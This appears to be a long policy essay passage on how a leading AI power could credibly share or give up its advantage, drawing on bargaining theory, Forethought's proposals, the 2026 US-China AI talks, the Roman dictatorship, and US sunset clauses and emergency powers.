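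Suppose a restrained government places a value of 30 on what it would lose by stepping back. It will keep its lead unless stepping back brings a reward, or avoids a penalty, worth at least 30. Because even a restrained government might break a promise to step back, rivals would learn less from a broken promise than from an act of trampling.

A promise to give up the lead, by contrast, doesn't have to last for ever. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an aggressive government takes over in Washington. The chance of this happening at least once is about 10% over five years and 33% over twenty. With a threshold of 20%, a rival might accept a promise to give up the lead after five years, but not an indefinite promise of restraint, because the risk would cross the threshold in the twelfth year. The rival still has to worry about a change of government before the handover, but a later change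 is much less dangerous once the United States has really given up its lead.

Relinquishment is also harder to fake. An aggressive government can copy a restrained government's spending and still exploit its full advantage afterwards. But if it copies a transfer of AI chips, it has fewer chips left. The rival then has less to fear, even if it learns nothing more about the government's intentions. Fearon's "compensation" works in this way, even if the United States transfers the chips only to avoid an attack. Inspectors can also count the chips that have arrived, although they can't easily rule out a secret reserve.

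If the United States gave away too much at once, it could face the opposite problem of having to trust a suddenly stronger China. Powell discusses Fearon's work on states that bargain over territory that makes its holder stronger. These states can keep making concessions without fighting if each one changes the balance of power only slightly, but a concession that changes it a lot, such as handing over a crucial mountain pass, can lead to war. A country can keep each concession small by transferring chips a few thousand at a time. Transferring model weights is more like handing over the mountain pass, because a single copy gives the receiver the whole model.

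Timing also matters. If all the transfers wait until the United States is dominant, the agreement depends on the kind of promise that the power shift problem undermines. Starting the transfers earlier means that China can still respond if the United States misses one. Signing the agreement before anyone knows which country will win also gives both a reason to want generous terms for the loser.

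## A sharing agreement between the United States and China made before either has won

An agreement signed before anyone has won works like insurance. Homeowners can insure each other against lightning only while nobody knows whose house it will strike. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI). The United States and China could agree to divide the resources that advanced AI will open up while each still fears losing the race for them. The leader here is whichever of the two later pulls ahead.

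MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, had already argued that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. They expect AI to pack a century of technological change into less than ten years, while treaty negotiators work no faster than before. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years. If technology moved at ten times its usual pace, talks of that length would span twenty-five years' worth of change.

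### Half for certain, or a gamble on everything

In Forethought's example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. If they race, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the loser falls to 1. If they share equally, each gets 5,000. Both value resources by their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same to them, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

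The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so a country with a chance w of winning values the race at 4w on average, the same as a guaranteed 10⁴ʷ units. At even odds that is 100 units, a fiftieth of what the equal split guarantees. The figure is low because losing is much worse than sharing. A country with 5,000 units would have everything if it doubled them once, while the loser would have to double its single unit more than twelve times to reach 5,000.

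The last column of the table shows how many of the 10,000 units remain once each side has received just enough to make up for not racing.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Worth of racing to the favourite | Worth of racing to the underdog | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

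The favourite prefers a guaranteed half to racing until its chance of winning reaches about 92.5%. Above that, some unequal split is still better than racing for both countries, unless the favourite is certain to win. At 95%, for example, both would gain from an agreement that gave the favourite 7,000 units and the underdog 3,000.

### Do states value resources this way?

Forethought assumes the logarithm without arguing for it, and the result depends heavily on it. Racing destroys almost nothing in this example, so the whole gain from sharing comes from the two governments' dislike of risk. A government that valued every unit equally would consider the even gamble worth 5,000.5 units and see no point in an equal split. One that valued resources by their square root, which implies a milder dislike of risk than the logarithm does, would consider the gamble worth 2,550 units and refuse an equal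 split once its chance of winning passed 70%.

The most realistic of these probably depends on what the government wants the resources for. If it wants security and prosperity for its own people, 5,000 units would be five hundred times what it has now, and the logarithm seems reasonable. A government that wants its political system to prevail everywhere has more use for the second half of the resources, and may also count whatever its rival gets as a loss. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states could use AI to dominate democracies is one reason to see it that way, although someone who shares that worry might still prefer an equal split to an even chance of Chinese dominance.

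The case for sharing also depends on how much the loser would keep. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, a favourite would refuse an equal split once its chance of winning passed 70%, even with logarithmic values. Believable promises of restraint from both sides would therefore weaken the case for sharing, because they would make defeat less terrible. But a real race could end in war, or with neither government in control of its AI. Sharing would save resources that racing might destroy, which gives even a government indifferent to risk a reason to sign.

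The two governments also need compatible estimates of their chances of winning. If each believes it has a 90% chance, each wants 3,981 of the 10,000 units, and they can still reach a deal. If each believes it has a 95% chance, they want about 12,600 units in total, so no division can satisfy both.

### Why the chance to sign runs out

Suppose the odds are even today, and that by next year a breakthrough will make one country a 90% favourite, though nobody knows which. The room for bargaining will fall from 9,800 units to 6,016, whichever country it is. Forethought shows that, from any starting odds, the room for bargaining shrinks on average if neither government expects the odds to move in a particular direction. This is because a swing towards one side takes away more room than an equal swing back would add.

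A favourite may still want to wait, since it could get much better terms if its lead grows. Forethought argues that the underdog can offer it enough to sign now. For instance, the two could adopt the average of the terms they expect to reach later, which both would prefer to an uncertain outcome because both dislike risk. The mathematics is sound, but in practice the favourite would have to explain to its public why it was promising resources to a rival it expected to beat.

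A signed agreement could still break down once one country has won. Under an equal split the winner would hold 5,000 units, but it could take the other 5,000 too. It agreed to share because it feared losing, and it no longer has that fear. This is the power shift problem again, and it is just as serious if the winner was sincere when it signed.

The example also shows roughly how strong enforcement would have to be. Suppose a signatory can try to seize everything, but is left with 1 unit if it fails. It then faces the same choice as it did before signing, so it cheats if it is more than 92.5% sure of success. A 10% chance of ruin would be enough to deter it, so enforcement could be far from perfect. For a government that valued resources by their square root, the chance of ruin would have to be about 30%. Enforcement must also leave a failed cheat worse off than if it had complied, because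 a signatory that simply went back to its 5,000 units would lose nothing by trying.

A country that might be cheated can also accept considerable risk. If each country is equally likely to win, one with logarithmic values would sign even if it saw a 45% chance that the other country would cheat and leave it with 1 unit.

### Enforcement without a higher authority

No court or police force has authority over the United States and China, so they would have to enforce the deal themselves. They could agree on how fast each may expand, monitor each other's data centres, factories and weapons, and retaliate if the other expanded faster. Suppose a country gains 1 unit this year by cheating, then loses 0.3 units in every later year through retaliation. If it values each year at 90% of the year before, its later losses add up to 2.7 units in today's terms, which is more than it gained. The American–Soviet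 arms control treaties worked somewhat like this, with satellites and inspectors monitoring each side.

Retaliation deters cheating only if the victim can still carry it out, so no single act of cheating can be allowed to be decisive. Forethought worries that a country could amass the key technologies in secret. Algorithms are harder to count than missile silos. It is also unclear what growing in step would mean when the United States has, on Parrack's estimate, about nine times China's computing power. Proportional growth would preserve that ratio, so an equal split would require the United States to let China catch up first.

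Each country could also keep a way to disable the other's AI, even if using it meant losing its own. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences for a similar reason, since a country that can't block retaliation has less to gain from striking first. The threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects under MAIM follows the same idea, and Mazarr's objections to it apply here too. The country that expects to get ahead also has the most to gain from ending its own vulnerability. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

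A less ambitious agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years or so, and leave the rest for later talks. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought suggests that this may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But none of them could have used Antarctica to overpower the others in the meantime. With AI, whichever country was stronger at the review would largely dictate the new terms. Both would know this and might race to improve their bargaining positions, which could make the first agreement collapse early.

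AI might also let governments bind themselves in new ways. A government could give an AI system control of some of its forces, with instructions to retaliate against cheating even when retaliation would no longer do any good. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", a system for launching its missiles after a strike had killed its leaders, was a crude forerunner, but an AI system could also answer a small violation with a small response. A government could even install systems that would damage its own economy or weapons if it broke the agreement. That would keep P, the penalty for breaking the promise, high after power had shifted.

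Such a system would be hard to verify. Chinese inspectors would have to establish that the American one would act against the United States, and that its builders had left themselves no way to switch it off. A system that nobody can overrule might also punish violations that never happened.

Forethought's most radical proposal is for the two countries to jointly build a military that enforces the agreement, run by AI systems that serve only that agreement. If humans ran such a force, everyone would want to capture it, since whoever controlled it could control everyone else. Forethought hopes that joint design could make the AI's motives tamper-proof and easy to verify, but that would be hard to do. A force able to defeat both countries would itself have a decisive strategic advantage, and a flaw known to only one country could give that country the advantage. A slower alternative is to merge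 overlapping functions until neither country can easily manage alone. Members of the European Union did this with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, but they weren't military rivals at the time.

Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not, and notes that the countries could combine several devices. That doesn't sound hopeless, since a moderate chance of ruin may be enough to deter cheating. Timing is a problem, however, because the AI-based devices require systems that both governments can inspect and trust. These may not exist until the race is well advanced, when the country favoured to win may no longer accept an equal split.

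### Sharing benefits instead of power

A smaller deal would be easier to keep. Suppose the two countries agreed to split only a tenth of future resources equally, with the winner taking the rest. The winner would have 9,500 units and the loser 500. With even odds and logarithmic values, each side would value this deal as much as about 2,180 guaranteed units, and the race only as much as 100. The winner would gain only 500 units by breaking the deal, so even a 1% risk of ruin would deter it from doing so.

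These figures make a small promise look like a good deal, but they don't account for whether each side can protect what it has. The loser might not keep its 500 units for long if a dominant rival could take them.

Most existing proposals for sharing between states are modest in this way. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe three things that a leading state could share:

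- resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and technical talent
- access to finished AI systems, through apps, connections to a company's servers, or open models
- money, such as cash transfers, shares in AI companies or payments from a global fund

In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis point out that money gives recipients the most flexibility but may not give them any part in developing AI. Computing power could help them build their own systems, but a leading state might hesitate to send it for that reason.

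A promise to share benefits is easier to believe than a promise to share power because the leader gives up less by keeping it. A country that AI has made many times richer can pay for another country's medicines without weakening itself, and may win customers and goodwill by doing so. In that case, S is close to K in the inequality. Keeping a promise to hand over chips or model weights would weaken the leader at a time when it could refuse.

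Once the leader has delivered, however, it is power that requires less trust, because the leader can't easily take it back. Justen (2024) treats credibility as a key challenge for such agreements and notes in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that benefits require more trust the more easily the giver can revoke them.

China might therefore believe an American offer of cheap medical AI and still have reason to attack American data centres. Justen thinks benefits alone may not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because the United States could later keep the technology to itself and leave China with little in return for stopping. Dennis and colleagues add that if recipients had planned around the benefits, a sudden withdrawal could leave them more vulnerable than before. A leading power could also threaten withdrawal to extract concessions.

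Some kinds of sharing could make the race worse. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling in which sharing AI technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, which tempts the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Justen raises the possibility that states would speed up their AI programmes to be paid more for slowing them down.

Justen suggests that the United States could make its promises more believable by building a record of kept commitments, inviting inspections, placing valuable assets in escrow and proceeding by small, reversible steps. China could, for example, halt its most advanced projects without dismantling them, and restart them if the United States broke its word. This would work well while AI progressed slowly, but during an intelligence explosion, China might be unable to make up for a pause of a few months. Justen warns that the power shift problem could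 defeat all these tools, perhaps even before power shifts, because other states may turn down deals they would otherwise like once they believe the United States will be able to break its promises without serious consequences.

### Binding people before they understand the stakes

Governments that sign early will know less about what they are signing away. Forethought regards this as the main objection to early deals, and cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government could similarly misjudge its claims to solar energy or other resources in space, which nobody yet knows how to value.

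Other countries have a further reason to object, because an agreement by two governments to divide the future between them could leave everyone else worse off. Forethought's basic case for early deals is that they benefit everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. That is plausible if one superpower would otherwise take everything, but less plausible if India, Europe and others would otherwise hold substantial power of their own.

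Forethought proposes several safeguards, mostly with deals between individuals in mind:

- a test of whether the parties understand what they are agreeing to
- an impartial way of cancelling a deal if a party badly misjudged it given what it could have known at the time
- a cap on how much anyone can commit, for example 10% of their eventual claim on future resources
- limits on what people may do with the resources, such as a ban on using them to build weapons

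Some of these would work badly for states. A right to cancel would give a newly dominant country a respectable excuse to leave just when it had to start sharing, and it would be hard to find a judge whose ruling that country had to accept. An expiry date has the same weakness as the staged agreements above. A cap on the amount shared seems better because it limits the damage from a foolish deal without offering either country a way out. The winner would also gain less by breaking a promise to share a tenth than a promise to share half.

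The objection also applies to waiting. If no agreement is in place when one country wins, that country will decide how to divide the resources, and it may be no wiser than the two governments were beforehand. This is a good reason to start with a limited agreement early, but hardly a reason to settle everything at once.

### The hotline and the summits of 2026

The American and Chinese governments took several steps on AI in the autumn of 2026, but none involved sharing power. They held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, they agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except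 that the White House uses the term "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. That would be valuable if each were watching the other for signs of a breakthrough, but it would not change the balance of power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could eventually help with verification, since inspectors on both sides would need an agreed way to measure what a model can do. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds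 Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had not said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise of restraint is hard to check because outsiders can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved a machine's choice. Bessent also said that competition over AI wouldn't affect the agreement, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

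An American rule that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). If such rules work, they raise the American chance of winning, and so the share the United States would demand in any deal. Bessent also said that China was probably many years behind in building its own chip industry. If American officials conclude that the United States is more than 92.5% likely to win, they will turn down an equal split even if they value resources as Forethought assumes. Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

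China's conduct in the trade talks suggests how it might approach a larger bargain. It is on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026, but AsiaOne reports that it has delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China has learned to fulfil its promises step by step. Holding something back gives China leverage if the United States takes a tougher line. A government with this attitude would probably prefer to exchange small concessions over several years rather than rely on one agreement to share the future.

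## Time limits: the Roman dictatorship and American sunset clauses

A leader that doesn't want to spend years trading concessions could instead set an end date for its lead from the start. Governments have long done this at home with powers that seemed both dangerous and necessary, granting them for a fixed period after which they end unless renewed. The leader in these cases is an official or government with exceptional power over its own country. These cases are easier than the AI case because judges, legislators and fellow citizens can object if the leader keeps the power past the end date.

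### Cincinnatus and the office he held

Livy tells the story of Cincinnatus in *Ab urbe condita*, his history of Rome. In 458 BC the neighbouring Aequi trapped a Roman consul and his army in their camp. The other consul seemed unequal to the crisis, so the Romans agreed to make Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus dictator. Messengers found him working on his farm of about two and a half acres. He raised an army, defeated the Aequi and came home in triumph. He resigned on the sixteenth day, although his term was six months.

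Even in this version, Cincinnatus stayed a little longer than the war required. His son Caeso had gone into exile after Volscius accused him of a fatal assault, and Cincinnatus kept the dictatorship until the Romans had convicted Volscius of lying. It was a small matter, but it shows how easily someone with emergency powers can find another good use for them.

Historians doubt much of the story of Cincinnatus, which is better evidence of what Romans admired than of what he did. Livy was writing more than four hundred years later, with few reliable records of the period. In his account, the soldiers march about twenty miles in one evening, each carrying twelve stakes, and then fence in an entire army before dawn. The plot resembles an episode from 217 BC, when a dictator rescued a commander named Minucius, as Cincinnatus does in the story, so later writers may have borrowed from it.

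When the Senate called for a dictator, one of the two consuls, Rome's chief magistrates, named him for a particular task, so a man couldn't normally appoint himself. Custom required the dictator to resign when he had finished the task, and after six months at the latest. He outranked the consuls and chose a deputy called the master of the horse, but the consuls, the Senate and the tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens, all stayed in place. A complete government was therefore ready to take over again when he left.

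According to Wilson's *Dictator* (2021), Romans used the dictatorship at least 85 times in three centuries, for tasks that ranged from repelling invaders to appeasing the gods. Wilson writes that they rarely deviated from the office's core principles. No dictator of this period is known to have made himself Rome's permanent ruler. If each had had a 5% chance of doing so, there would have been only about a 1% chance that none of the 85 did.

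One exception came in 363 BC when, according to Roman tradition, a consul appointed Lucius Manlius dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual meant to end a plague. Manlius started conscripting men for a war instead. The tribunes united against him, he resigned, and one of them prosecuted him the following year. Everyone knew his task and could see that he had exceeded it, and other officials still had the standing to stop him.

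### Why the limit stopped binding

Wilson recounts that the Romans then appointed no dictators for 120 years, until Sulla revived the office, which Caesar later transformed. In 82 BC, when Sulla had just won a civil war and both consuls were dead, a stand-in official proposed a law that made Sulla dictator to write laws and restore order to the state. The law had no end date, and the task had no obvious end.

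The army had changed too. The early dictators commanded citizens who had farms to get back to, and new consuls would take office within months. Sulla's soldiers had served for years and relied on their general to get them land. They had already marched on Rome for him once, in 88 BC. In the inequality S ≥ K − P, the penalty P that other Romans could impose on a dictator who stayed in power had fallen from very high to almost nothing.

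Yet Sulla resigned after a few years. By then he had killed or ruined his leading opponents, settled his veterans on confiscated land, and rewritten the constitution. He could retire safely and had already got most of what he wanted from power, so S was close to K. An AI leader could likewise use its lead to settle everything important and then step back on schedule. Rivals who had asked only for an end date would gain little from its keeping that promise.

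Caesar held the dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC, then for longer terms, including one of ten years, and finally for life. According to the biographer Suetonius, Caesar said that Sulla had shown he didn't know his political ABC by giving up the dictatorship. Assassins killed Caesar soon after he accepted the lifetime appointment, and the Romans abolished the office.

### The Patriot Act's expiry dates

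A sunset clause is the modern version of the six-month limit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave investigators broad new surveillance powers. Many legislators were uneasy about it, so they set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent in March 2006 and set new expiry dates for the other two. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, Section 215, allowed the government to demand business records, and the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress kept extending both, along with a 2004 provision on suspects who act alone.

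In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the bulk collection. When the provisions next came up for renewal, in 2015, a few senators held out and all three lapsed on 1 June. Congress restored them the next day in a law that ended the bulk programme. They lapsed again in March 2020 and Congress didn't restore them, though the government could still use them for investigations already under way.

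So the clause ended two of the sixteen powers after more than eighteen years. It also gave critics of the phone programme a vote that the leadership couldn't avoid, two years after Snowden revealed the programme.

### Section 702 after it expired

Another surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, reached its expiry date in 2026. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The main controversy is that the FBI can search the collected messages, without a warrant, for those of Americans who communicate with the targets.

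The 2024 renewal of Section 702 ran until 20 April 2026. That month, Republican defections defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one (Michigan Public, 2026), and Congress postponed the deadline by ten days. The House then passed a three-year renewal that the Senate declined to take up (The Washington Times, 2026), so both chambers agreed on another short extension, to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a further extension. Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since its creation, as the privacy group EPIC had predicted in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

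The collection continued after the official expiry. A special court approves it for up to a year at a time, and had reportedly done so in March, a month before the first deadline. Under the 2008 law, such orders stay in force until they expire, even if the authority behind them has lapsed. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply with them and that the court can hold companies in contempt if they refuse. After an earlier surveillance law lapsed in 2008, the court ruled that orders under it also remained in force. The present orders run until 17 March 2027, over nine months after the official expiry.

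In early June, the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees prepared for the lapse by asking Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap.

By November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to restore the power before the newly elected Congress took office, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that one plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill, though the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed it. A sunset clause doesn't specify which legislators will vote on renewal, so a power's supporters can try to hold the vote while the legislature's membership still favours them.

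### Emergencies that presidents renew every year

The journalist Becky Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee discovered the United States was still formally in four states of emergency, one dating from the bank failures of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, lists three safeguards: emergencies would expire after a year unless the president renewed them, Congress could end one at any time without the president's signature, and Congress would consider every six months whether to do so.

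In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't use resolutions of this kind to overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto them. Congress therefore needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) calls that majority effectively insurmountable. Emergencies still expire after one year unless renewed, but the president can renew them without Congress.

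Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists only one of the first 33 emergencies, declared between November 1979 and September 2001, as having expired under the one-year rule. Even then, President Barack Obama had declared another emergency with the same practical effect. Presidents revoked 22 of the 33, sometimes replacing one with another. Nine were still in force in June 2026, including the oldest, which President Jimmy Carter declared during the Iran hostage crisis. The legal status of one is unclear because nobody seems ever to have renewed or ended it. In 2018 a second emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months because the renewal notice came late, but it is still in force today.

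About fifty national emergencies are now in force in the United States. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48, though published counts differ by a few. In September 2026 Trump renewed the post-9/11 emergency for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the White House had declared a new emergency over the security of the electricity grid (*Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026).

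Most of these emergencies are less alarming than they sound, since they are the legal basis for economic sanctions. The United States and Iran never settled their dispute, so renewing the Iran emergency every year may be reasonable. But one of the nine matters for AI because it kept a government power in force after its sunset clause took effect. In August 2001 the law behind American export controls was about to expire, and President George W. Bush declared an emergency so that the controls could continue without it. Presidents were still renewing that emergency in 2025, seven years after Congress had passed a permanent replacement for the law.

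The Act seemed to work for decades, while presidents mostly chose not to stretch it for purposes other than sanctions. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts five declarations of emergencies for other purposes before 2019, all in response to sudden events. Trump then declared an emergency to pay for a border wall while saying there was no need to hurry. In January 2025 he declared another because, he said, the country produced too little energy. His administration meanwhile tried to block wind farms, as Diamond points out, and he extended the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation.

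The Iran emergency and Section 702 both had expiry dates, and in both cases the government badly wanted to continue. Section 702 lapsed because renewing it required the House, the Senate and the president to agree, whereas the president can renew an emergency alone. If a president has a 95% chance of renewing an emergency each year, it will last twenty years on average. If two other bodies also had to agree, each deciding independently and just as likely to say yes, the yearly chance of renewal would fall to 86% and the average to seven years. Real legislatures aren't independent of presidents, so the difference would be smaller, but who must agree to a renewal can matter more than how often it comes up.

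### Emergency powers and democratic decline

If emergency powers change the governments that hold them, an expiry date may come too late. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, that would raise it to about 3.2%. At those rates, the risk over ten years would rise from 18% to 28%.

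This doesn't establish that the emergencies caused the decline. A crisis serious enough to justify emergency powers could damage a democracy by itself, and a leader who plans to weaken the courts has a motive to declare an emergency first. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse. *Autocratization by Decree*, their later revision of the paper, describes emergencies as ideal tools for eroding institutions while keeping up an appearance of legality.

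If governments with emergency powers are more likely to turn authoritarian, a rival deciding whether to trust an AI leader should expect a greater type shift problem when that leader's government has just taken emergency control of its AI industry. The rival may not need to know which explanation is right.

The cause of democratic decline matters for designing a time limit. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, considers three ways terrorism might harm democracies: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. An expiry date on emergency powers does nothing about populism, and it may leave the new agencies, databases and staff in place. Leaders can also avoid formal declarations. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used formal emergency measures in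 Jammu and Kashmir, but also issued so many orders through other channels that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A sunset clause tied to a formal declaration would not cover those orders.

### What would expire

A sunset clause ends officials' legal permission to do something, but much of an AI lead consists of things that keep working without permission. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so the leader could never prove that it had deleted every copy. The researchers would also remember how they had built it. A leader with the most money and the best factories would replace its chips as they wore out.

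A time limit could end a leader's legal privileges, such as a ban on rival projects, first claim on the best chips, or exemption from competition law. Suppose a treaty gave one project a ten-year monopoly on training the largest models. When it expired, other countries would regain the right to train them, but they would be starting ten years behind. Expiry might be enough if the lead would fade on its own. If the lead compounds, the treaty would also need to schedule a transfer, for example by requiring the project to hand over a set number of working chips by a set date.

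The drafters would also have to deal with work still in progress at the deadline. Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law expired because a court had approved a year of collection shortly beforehand. An AI project could start a huge training run in the final month, or sign ten-year contracts for electricity and chips, and then argue that stopping would be wasteful. Nine extra months of surveillance is a modest overrun, but nine extra months during an intelligence explosion might be decisive. A safer rule would bar the leader from starting anything it couldn't finish before the deadline.

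### Who declares the danger past

Without a fixed end date, someone has to decide when the danger has passed. The leading power is a poor judge because it has an interest in saying the danger continues, but its rivals have the opposite bias and less information.

Experience may not settle whether the danger has passed. If nothing goes wrong while the leader is in control, the danger may be gone, or the leader's control may be working. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and that if the danger persists, a visible disaster will get past the leader's controls in 5% of years. Ten years without such a disaster would then lower the chance that the danger persists only from 50% to 37%. A leader who honestly wanted to step back could still decide to wait.

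Fear of blame also encourages officials to renew emergencies. An official who ends an emergency just before an attack will be remembered for it, while hardly anyone will notice an unnecessary twentieth renewal. This probably explains many routine renewals better than hunger for power does.

An alternative is to let the leader's own legislature decide. Section 702 suggests that this would protect the leader's citizens much better than its rivals. The proposed warrant rule would cover only searches for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, points out that agencies could still search the data of foreigners, who are the programme's targets, without a warrant. Foreigners can't vote for members of Congress, but in an AI deal China would be relying on Congress to give up an American advantage for China's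 benefit.

Independent scientists might do better on technical questions, such as whether a method reliably keeps AI systems under control. They would have no special authority on whether an authoritarian rival was still dangerous, which was Amodei's second reason for wanting democracies to lead. An agreement could therefore define the danger narrowly, as the Romans defined a dictator's task, and leave out the rival's character. A leader that mainly feared its rival would refuse those terms, but the other parties would at least learn that before signing anything.

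### A date or a condition

Suppose that each year the danger has a 10% chance of ending and, as before, an aggressive government has a 2% chance of taking power in the leading country. The table shows both risks for several handover dates.

| Handover after | Chance the danger remains | Chance an aggressive government has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 59% | 10% |
| 10 years | 35% | 18% |
| 20 years | 12% | 33% |
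| 30 years | 4% | 45% |

No fixed date keeps both the risk of handing over too early and the risk of handing over too late low. It would be better to hand over when an honest certifier declares the danger over, which would happen after ten years on average and never too early. But if the certifier always says "not yet", the promise is worthless. The choice therefore depends mostly on how far the parties trust the certifier, and rivals who trust nobody should prefer a fixed date despite these risks.

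A law can set an end date and make each extension harder to get than the last. South Africa's constitution does this for states of emergency. An emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of members, and each later one needs 60%. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed thresholds that rise to 80%. Under such a rule, a small minority can eventually end an emergency, though it would be taking a serious risk if the danger were real.

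For an AI lead, other countries would need to hold some of the votes, or the rising threshold would have the same weakness as leaving the decision to Congress. Alternatively, the leader could be required to transfer a tenth of its remaining chips for each extension, which would leave it with less than half of them after seven extensions. This would discourage delay by a leader that was only pretending to be worried. It would be a poor rule if the danger came from too many people having powerful AI, because an honest leader would have to add to the danger every time it asked for more time.

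### What a date can still do

Even with a time limit, someone has to make the leader stop. Roman dictators needed soldiers who would obey them, and Section 702 depends on companies that own the networks. The Congressional Research Service cites commentators who say those companies could challenge government orders or be reluctant to comply after the lapse. An AI leader might depend on foreign chip factories, power companies and its own engineers, all of whom could refuse to continue after an agreed date. Their refusal would matter less as AI took over their work, a concern similar to Katzke and Futerman's about power at home.

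A fixed date helps a leader's suppliers act together, because everyone can see when it has passed and knows that everyone else can see it too. If the leader promises only to step back "when it is safe", each supplier has to judge whether the promise has been broken, and may hesitate to be the first to object.

Sunsets also make supporters of a power defend it in public. Because Section 702 was temporary, its critics only had to block a renewal, whereas limiting a permanent power would have meant passing a law against the president's wishes. The 2024 renewal wrote limits on FBI searches for Americans' communications into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* quotes FBI figures showing that the yearly number of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Nobody can say how much of that drop the sunset caused, but the approaching vote gave the FBI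 good reason to behave better.

Renewal votes can also address the type shift problem. In the spring of 2026 Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support for renewing Section 702 collapsed, Sledge reports. Legislators who had trusted one set of officials with the power were unwilling to trust another, and the expiry date let them act on that distrust.

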